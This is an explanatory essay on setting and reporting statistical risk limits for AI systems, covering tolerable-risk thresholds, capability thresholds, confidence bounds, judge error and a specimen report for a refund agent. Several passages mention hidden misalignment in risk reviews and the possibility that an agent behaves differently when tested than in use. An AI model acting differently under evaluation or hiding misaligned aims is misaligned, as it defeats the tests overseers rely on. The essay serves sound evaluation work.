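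An AI system could be required to do no worse than what it replaces. If a self-driving car crashes less than a human driver, keeping it off the road until it is perfect will lead to more deaths. Developers can also test this standard. If human staff mishandle one refund in 1,000, about 3,000 episodes without a mishandled refund would support, at 95% confidence, the claim that the agent is no worse, compared with the 440,000 required for the harm total above.

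Comparing an AI system's error rate with a human's works best when the system does the same job, in the same amount, as the human did. A chatbot that answers medical questions at midnight often isn't replacing a doctor, so its mistakes add to the total. Copies of one model can also fail together, which human workers rarely do, so a model with the same average error rate as humans may still carry a much greater risk of mass failure.

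The baseline for measuring a new model's added risk is harder to choose when other AI systems already exist. Koessler and colleagues ask whether it should be a world without AI, a world with competitors' models or a world with the company's own earlier models. If each company may subtract the risk that its competitors would create anyway, all of them can behave recklessly while calling their own contributions small. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers use inconsistent baselines.

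People who favour weighing costs and benefits point out that money for safety is limited. If $1 million would prevent one death when spent on one product and ten when spent on another, nine more people die if a company spends it on the first. Measuring all harms in the same unit also lets a company compare cyberattacks with medical errors and explain why it accepted one risk and not another.

Weighing harms against benefits is less convincing when they fall on different people, since a large enough profit could justify almost any harm to a small group. HSE objects that this method sets no upper limit on risk, so it combines the method with absolute limits. The benefits are also hard to measure. Koessler and colleagues report that maritime regulators looked to aviation to estimate how much benefit justifies one death, using airlines' revenue as a proxy for the benefit to society. For AI, revenue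 would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

One approach is to set a separate, near-zero limit on the risk of catastrophe. If an AI agent pays out wrong refunds, the company can compensate its customers and fix the agent, but human extinction would leave nobody to compensate or to learn from the mistake. Most of the people at risk have also had no say in whether to take that risk. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed that the risk of extinction from AI should be no more than about one in 100 million a year.

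That figure is less extreme than it sounds. With about eight billion people alive, it corresponds to an average of 80 deaths a year, without counting future generations. Each person's annual risk is one in 100 million, a hundredth of the level HSE considers broadly acceptable.

The main difficulty with a limit of one in 100 million per year is showing that a system meets it. Showing this at 95% confidence from the system's record alone would take 300 million years without a catastrophe, so the evidence has to come from an argument about the design. If that argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, the yearly risk if it is wrong must be no more than one in a million, or the total risk will exceed the limit. Critics can add that AI might reduce other dangers, such as pandemics. A system that cut the yearly risk of extinction from other causes by one in a million would more than justify adding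 a risk of one in 100 million.

A defender of the strict limit can answer that the supposed benefit also needs evidence, and that less dangerous systems might provide the same benefit. On this view, a company that can't show its system is safe enough should not build it, and the difficulty of showing this is no reason to raise the limit.

### Limits that no test can support

Some engineers think such numbers do more harm than good. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to applying failure rates to software at all. Unlike a metal part, which wears out, a program fails because of a mistake that was there from the beginning. They describe a program whose counter returns to zero after 65,535 runs. The program works perfectly until then and fails on the next run, so an evaluator who stopped just before the failure would have great confidence in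 it. A table they reproduce requires three billion hours without failure, at 95% confidence, for the most demanding safety level in IEC 61508, an international standard. They conclude that the statistical methods produce overoptimistic predictions.

The counter's failure depends on earlier runs, which breaks the assumption that episodes are independent. This is a weaker objection to testing a chatbot that starts every conversation afresh, but an agent with lasting memory could fail in the same way.

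A more general worry is that people will gain confidence in a system merely because a strict requirement has been set. Suppose a regulator requires ε = 10⁻¹¹ and the developer has run a million clean tests. Those tests support a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶, about 300,000 times too high. If the regulator then accepts evidence of good engineering practice instead, the public may believe that the system has been shown to meet 10⁻¹¹. Littlewood and Strigini saw this happen with aircraft software, under rules that required a very low failure rate but allowed evidence that could not establish it. They report that some engineers they respect call such figures a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion. Requirements have since become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had to fail at most once in ten million demands, and the system for a later reactor design at most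 once in a billion.

Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probabilities. They argue that people who prefer to rely on good engineering practice still have to say which practices lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about frequency. They also consider a calculation useful if it shows that nobody has grounds for confidence in a failure probability of 10⁻⁹.

In their view, a regulator who learns this can refuse to allow the system, allow it despite limited confidence that it meets the requirement, or set a less strict requirement, at least for its early use. The last choice turns a technical dispute into an openly political one about how much risk society will accept. For the health service, a regulator might say that the tests support a limit of 1,000 serious violations a year and ask the public whether the benefits justify that risk. The public could then make an informed decision,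 including a decision to refuse.

### What AI companies and regulators do

In 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. The companies could express these thresholds as a probability of harm or in other ways, such as a model's capabilities. Koessler and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already chosen capabilities. Under a *capability threshold*, a company has to add safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help produce biological weapons.

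Koessler and colleagues thought that limits on risk were better in principle than capability thresholds, but that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to base release decisions on. They advised companies to choose a tolerable risk first, work out which capabilities would exceed it, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. A company that didn't start from a tolerable risk might unknowingly set one threshold at a much higher level of risk than another. Koessler and colleagues left the numbers blank even in their example of a risk limit, under which AI must not raise the likelihood of a cyberattack causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points.

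Two years later, the first step was still largely missing. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers mostly decide what is acceptable based on what a system can do, and seldom on the likelihood and severity of harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but set no maximum probability for it.

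European rules leave the choice to companies as well. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, each company that signs must define measurable tiers of risk, explain why they are appropriate and leave a safety margin. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, and the company may add estimates of risk. The Code sets no maximum probability of harm. The EU's AI Act does set a numerical threshold, 10²⁵ computing operations used to train a model, but it is used to identify models that need closer attention, not to decide whether their risk is acceptable.

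Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main conclusions in words rather than numbers. It calls the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) "low". It describes severe, hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from such misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers could interpret these phrases very differently. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of unmitigated misalignment is 2%. If they mean 0.1% and 90%, the chance is 0.01%, which is 200 times lower.

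*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

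The last criticism is the most serious, because a method that would produce a low risk estimate whether or not the risk was low provides almost no evidence. In the terms of a sample-based guarantee, its β would be close to 1. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was also limited, because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

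METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review with much greater access to Anthropic's private data, covered the risk that AI might speed up AI research. The evaluators again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but they thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report. Koessler and colleagues' argument for setting a limit in advance depends on the company keeping to that limit, or at least needing outside approval to change it.

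## How should evaluators report what they found?

Suppose an evaluator runs the refund agent on 20,000 requests and finds no violations, and the company then advertises a "0% failure rate". The figure is correct for the test, but customers will think it describes the agent, and no finite test can show that V is zero.

### Rewriting "0% failure rate"

The company could start by reporting the counts, 0 violations in 20,000 episodes, because a test with no violations in 20 episodes would also give 0%. Rounding can also hide failures. For example, 99 violations in 20,000 episodes is 0.495%, which rounds to 0% but would mean 49,500 violations a day at ten million daily requests.

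The company should then explain what the counts imply about new episodes. By the rule of three, the evaluator can be 95% confident that V is at most 3/20,000, or 1.5 in 10,000. Few readers can tell whether that rate is good, so the company should multiply it by the planned use. At ten million requests a day, that limit is an average of about 1,500 violations a day. Because this is an average, an agent exactly at the limit would exceed 1,500 on about half of all days.

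Both numbers depend on assumptions, which belong in the same statement:

> In a test of 20,000 requests picked at random from September's traffic, version 4.2 of the agent sent no refunds to the wrong person. We are 95% confident that it sends a refund to the wrong person in at most 1.5 of every 10,000 requests like these. At ten million requests a day, that would allow an average of up to 1,500 such refunds a day. We assume that the test requests were independent, that future requests will resemble them, that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in use, and that our judge missed no refunds sent to the wrong person.

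The company may complain that this makes a perfect result sound alarming, and the true number may indeed be far below 1,500. Testing 200,000 clean episodes would lower the limit to 150 a day. A company that advertises "0%" has no such reason to test more, because it could make the same claim after 20 clean episodes.

### What readers need to know

Evaluators should define the violation and the episode precisely, because the same runs can produce very different percentages. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a proposed minimum standard for testing AI programming tools, illustrates this with invented results for one model, which scores 66% on a single set of outputs and 33% on average over 100 sets. It scores 86% if one success in five attempts is enough, and 93% if only the best of ten counts. When evaluators count violations instead of successes, extra attempts make a model look worse, since a user who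 tries five times has five chances to get a harmful answer. Evaluators should also state the period that exposure covers, because 1,500 violations a day is very different from 1,500 a year.

Readers also need to know where the test episodes came from, when the evaluator collected them and which kinds of request they leave out. *New Report* announces a guide to the statistics of AI tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026. The announcement distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the wider population is larger because the test contains only some of that population's questions. A limit on V concerns the wider population, so an evaluator who has only a fixed list of questions must explain what population they represent.

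Evaluators should report the number of episodes along with the number of violations and the effective sample size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the number of groups of related questions as well as the number of questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that shared a passage made the standard error for Anthropic's models about three times as large, so the effective sample size was only about 1,000 independent questions.

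Evaluators should state ε and β separately, since readers easily mistake 95% confidence for 95% safety. They should also give the expected number of violations at the planned use and, to prepare readers for growth, at ten times that use. For the refund agent, the second figure is 15,000 a day, assuming new customers send requests similar to those of current customers.

Evaluators should report the judge's error rate separately. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. That works for common mistakes but not for rare violations. If the violation rate V is 0.0001, a random sample of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing no violations, and a sample without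 violations can't show how many the judge misses. Evaluators should therefore also report how many known violations the judge catches.

Readers can't correct for a lucky pass unless evaluators report how many versions and tests the developers tried. The same guidance advises evaluators who adjust a test as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

The report must also identify what the evaluator tested. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft, requires enough information to tell whether a given model is the one described. But its templates cover only a model's architecture and parameters, because Amironesei and Dunietz found that methods for documenting whole systems are less mature. Such a description would omit the refund agent's payment rule, although removing that rule could change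 V completely. Evaluators should therefore list the weights, instructions, tools and filters together.

Finally, evaluators should state what would void the claim, such as new weights, a new tool or expansion into another country. The limit allows many wrong refunds, so a single one would not void the claim. But if V is within the limit and violations are independent, the company should almost never confirm more than about 1,620 violations in a day. Publishing that number in advance would let outsiders see when the claim has failed.

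### A limit for each level of severity

Suppose the evaluator also recorded less serious faults in the same 20,000 episodes.

| Fault | Violations in the test | 95% limit | Average per day at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late refund or rude reply | 40 | 26 in 10,000 | 26,000 |
| Refund of the wrong amount | 2 | 3.1 in 10,000 | 3,100 |
| Refund to the wrong person | 0 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 1,500 |

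The overall rate is 42 in 20,000, or 0.21%. An agent that sent 40 refunds to the wrong person and was late with two would have the same overall rate, so the average alone can't tell a company which agent to release. The table also reveals a weakness in the test. The company would presumably want wrong payments to be far rarer than wrong amounts, but the evidence supports a limit only about half as high. (The 95% confidence applies to each limit separately, not to all three together.)

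Researchers at Princeton University make a similar case in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They point out that ordinary accuracy scores count an answer in the wrong format and a deleted production database as equal failures. They want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity as well as the average. When they examined full records of AI agents on τ-bench, a simulated customer service test, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the final accuracy scores would not have revealed.

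### Choosing β before the test

An evaluator who chooses β after seeing the results can adjust it until the agent passes. Suppose the company's target is a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. The clean test of 20,000 episodes is enough to show that the agent meets this target at 86% confidence, but not at 95%. If the evaluator planned to use 95% but switches to 86%, an agent whose failure rate is just over the target has a 14% chance of passing, instead of the 5% that the company had promised to allow.

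The right β depends on how bad a false claim would be, how many claims the company will make, how much each episode costs and how far the evaluator trusts the assumptions. Before the test, the chance of ending up with a false claim is at most β plus the chance that an assumption fails. The table shows that total for a limit of 1.5 in 10,000, if the evaluator thinks there is a 2% chance that some assumption fails.

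| β | Clean episodes needed | Chance of a false claim, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20,000 | 7% |
| 0.01 | 30,700 | 3% |
| 0.001 | 46,100 | 2.1% |
| 0.000001 | 92,100 | 2.0001% |

Going from the first row to the second takes 10,700 more episodes and lowers the total by four percentage points. Going from the third to the last takes 46,000 more and lowers it by only 0.1 points, so checking the assumptions is again a better use of effort than running more episodes.

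Control engineers' usual β of 10⁻⁵ or less makes sense when a simulator can generate thousands of independent cases with little effort. For an AI agent in public use, such a small β could mislead readers into thinking the whole claim is 99.999% certain.

### Guarantees, estimates and judgements

A report may contain three kinds of number. The limit of 1.5 in 10,000 is a guarantee, because it follows from the counts and the listed assumptions. A forecast from near misses is an estimate, which could be badly wrong even if nobody made a mistake. The 2% chance that an assumption fails is an expert's judgement.

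Combining a test result with a judgement can make the judgement look like a guarantee. Suppose a test supports an upper limit of 1.5 wrong payments in 10,000, or 1,500 a day, and an engineer believes that a new payment rule will block 99% of them. That would lower the limit to 15 a day. The company could easily publish the 15 as a test result, even though the hundredfold reduction is one engineer's opinion. If the rule blocks only 90%, the limit is 150 a day. The evaluator should publish the 1,500 as the guarantee, give the 99% separately as a judgement, and name the person or team responsible for that judgement.

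### Error bars when failures are rare

The usual error bar comes from the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. For an observed failure rate p in N episodes, the 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/N).

Miller recommends this method for language-model tests in general. But when p is 0, the formula gives 0% ± 0%, which implies certainty. The version that allows for related questions also gives ± 0%, because it measures how much the results vary, and here they are all identical.

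Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models whose true scores they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They consider these intervals suitable for tests with thousands of questions. For rare failures, however, the intervals' accuracy depends more on the number of violations than on the number of questions. Two violations in 20,000 episodes give an interval of −0.4 to 2.4 violations per 10,000 episodes, which includes impossible negative rates.

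For a safety guarantee, the exact Clopper–Pearson limit is better than the Wilson limit, which is an approximation. After 20,000 clean episodes, the one-sided Wilson limit is 1.35 in 10,000. An agent with a slightly higher failure rate has a 6.7% chance of a clean test, which is more than the 5% the evaluator promised. Bowyer and colleagues find the exact interval wider than necessary and recommend a Bayesian or Wilson interval instead, which is reasonable for comparing models' scores.

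Statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty can give narrower intervals. NIST demonstrates this with 22 language models on three benchmarks, but notes that the method needs more assumptions than a simple average and that evaluators should disclose them.

### Official guidance

Official guidance now encourages error bars but seldom requires them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft voluntary guidance in January 2026, including a section on analysing and reporting results. According to the news site Executive Gov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and advises against applying results beyond a test's intended scope.

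Amironesei and Dunietz's templates are less demanding. Their standard profile for AI models recommends reporting evaluation results, but it mentions confidence intervals only as an example in an optional field. A company could therefore follow the template fully and still publish "0%" without an interval. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science doesn't cover interpreting results or testing how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, the two subjects most relevant to a limit on V.

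### Recent reports

Miller found in 2024 that most question-and-answer test results were reported without error bars. Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models was an exception, though Miller thinks its intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow because they didn't account for questions that shared a passage. Broadwater notes that safety tests typically run each prompt only one to three times, which is a further problem.

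Developers' more recent publications vary in how they report results. OpenAI's deployment simulation gave rates per 100,000 replies, while Anthropic's August 2026 risk report stated its conclusions in words, so readers can't calculate a number of violations from them.

A pilot programme by NIST (2025) shows why evaluators should report the cases they could not decide. Ordinary users and people trying to cause failures chatted with AI applications that had to avoid revealing television plots, recommending unsuitable food or giving false travel information. Four annotators recorded whether each application had broken its rules. Before calibration, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times, and another 223 records had no determination. The violation rate is 29% if we count only the yes and no answers, and 40% if we also count the 111 uncertain ones as violations.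 The calibrated results were 49 yes and 218 no, or 18%.

The same choice would matter even more in the refund test. If the judge could not decide ten of the 20,000 episodes and the evaluator dropped them, the limit would stay at 1.5 in 10,000. Counting all ten as violations would raise it to 8.5 in 10,000. The evaluator should publish both limits or have somebody examine the ten episodes. NIST also recorded a violation when an application withheld information it was allowed to give, so NIST's rates combine excessive caution with dangerous answers.

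*PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models adapt to a user's state of mind, is closer to what readers need. It reports 13 safety failures in 360 cases, or 3.61%, with an exact 95% interval of 1.94% to 6.10%. It also gives results for each model. Claude had 3 failures in 90 cases, with an interval of 0.69% to 9.43%. Anyone planning to use Claude needs this wider interval, because the overall interval combines results from several models.

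The same paper reports 6 failures in 72 cases for models that followed the recommended policy and 1 in 72 for those without it. The interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points, which includes zero, so the paper presents the result as a hypothesis for further study. It also reports that the raters agreed on 99.72% of cases. High agreement is reassuring, but two raters can miss the same violation, so it does not replace a test with known violations.

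### Would such reports overwhelm readers or help attackers?

Amironesei and Dunietz warn that long, detailed documents can overwhelm readers, especially the public. They suggest publishing different versions for different audiences, or a clear structure that lets readers skip what they don't need, but they acknowledge that several versions take more work to maintain. For the refund agent, a customer could read one sentence, a business buyer could read a one-page table, and a statistician could download the results. The sentence for customers must still include the limit, because details elsewhere won't correct the impression that "0%" alone gives.

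Attackers are a more serious concern, because results that help a buyer judge a model can also help somebody misuse it. An attacker gains very little from the total number of episodes, the limit and the confidence, but gains a great deal from a wording that made the model fail, and can also gain a great deal from a breakdown by type of request. If a company publishes that its agent mishandles 10% of disputed refunds, fraudsters will know to target those refunds.

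The Princeton researchers want evaluators to release full transcripts, because outsiders can't check safety judgements without them. A company could give sensitive transcripts and breakdowns to a regulator or an independent evaluator and publish them after fixing the fault. Keeping the test requests private also prevents developers from training later models on them. Until publication, the public report should state what the company has withheld and who has seen it. Otherwise a company could use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing failure rate.

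### A specimen report

The report below is invented. It uses the same clean test of 20,000 episodes, but here 10,000 customers made two requests each, and the judge is imperfect. With an assumed correlation of 0.2 within each pair, the effective sample size is about 16,700. The judge caught 95 of 100 known violations, which gives 97.5% confidence that it catches at least 89% of similar ones. Using 97.5% confidence for the test as well keeps the combined confidence at 95%. The upper limit on the violation rate is ln(1/0.025) / (16,700 × 0.89), or about 2.5 in 10,000.

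| Item | **Invented example** | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| System covered | Refund agent 4.2, with the weights, instructions, tools and filters released on 1 December 2026 | Fact |
| Violation | Any refund to someone other than the customer who paid | Definition |
| Episode | One refund request, from first message to final payment or refusal | Definition |
| Sampling | Two requests each from 10,000 customers picked at random, September 2026 | Fact |
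| Result | 20,000 episodes, no violations, none undecided | Count |
| Effective sample size | About 16,700 | Estimate, with an assumed correlation of 0.2 |
| Judge | Caught 95 of 100 known violations | Count |
| Risk limit ε | 2.5 in 10,000 | Guarantee, if the assumptions hold |
| Confidence 1 − β | 95%, chosen before the test | Part of the guarantee |
| At ten million requests a day | At most 2,500 violations a day on average | Guarantee, if the assumptions hold |
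| At 100 million requests a day | At most 25,000 violations a day on average | Guarantee, if new requests are similar |
| Versions and tests | Six versions built, one chosen before the test, one test run | Fact |
| Main assumptions | Customers are independent of one another, future requests are similar, and the agent doesn't behave differently when tested | Assumption |
| Chance that an assumption fails | About 2%, according to the evaluation team | Judgement |
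| Claim void if | The system changes, the company enters a new country, or staff confirm more than 2,700 violations in a day | Condition |
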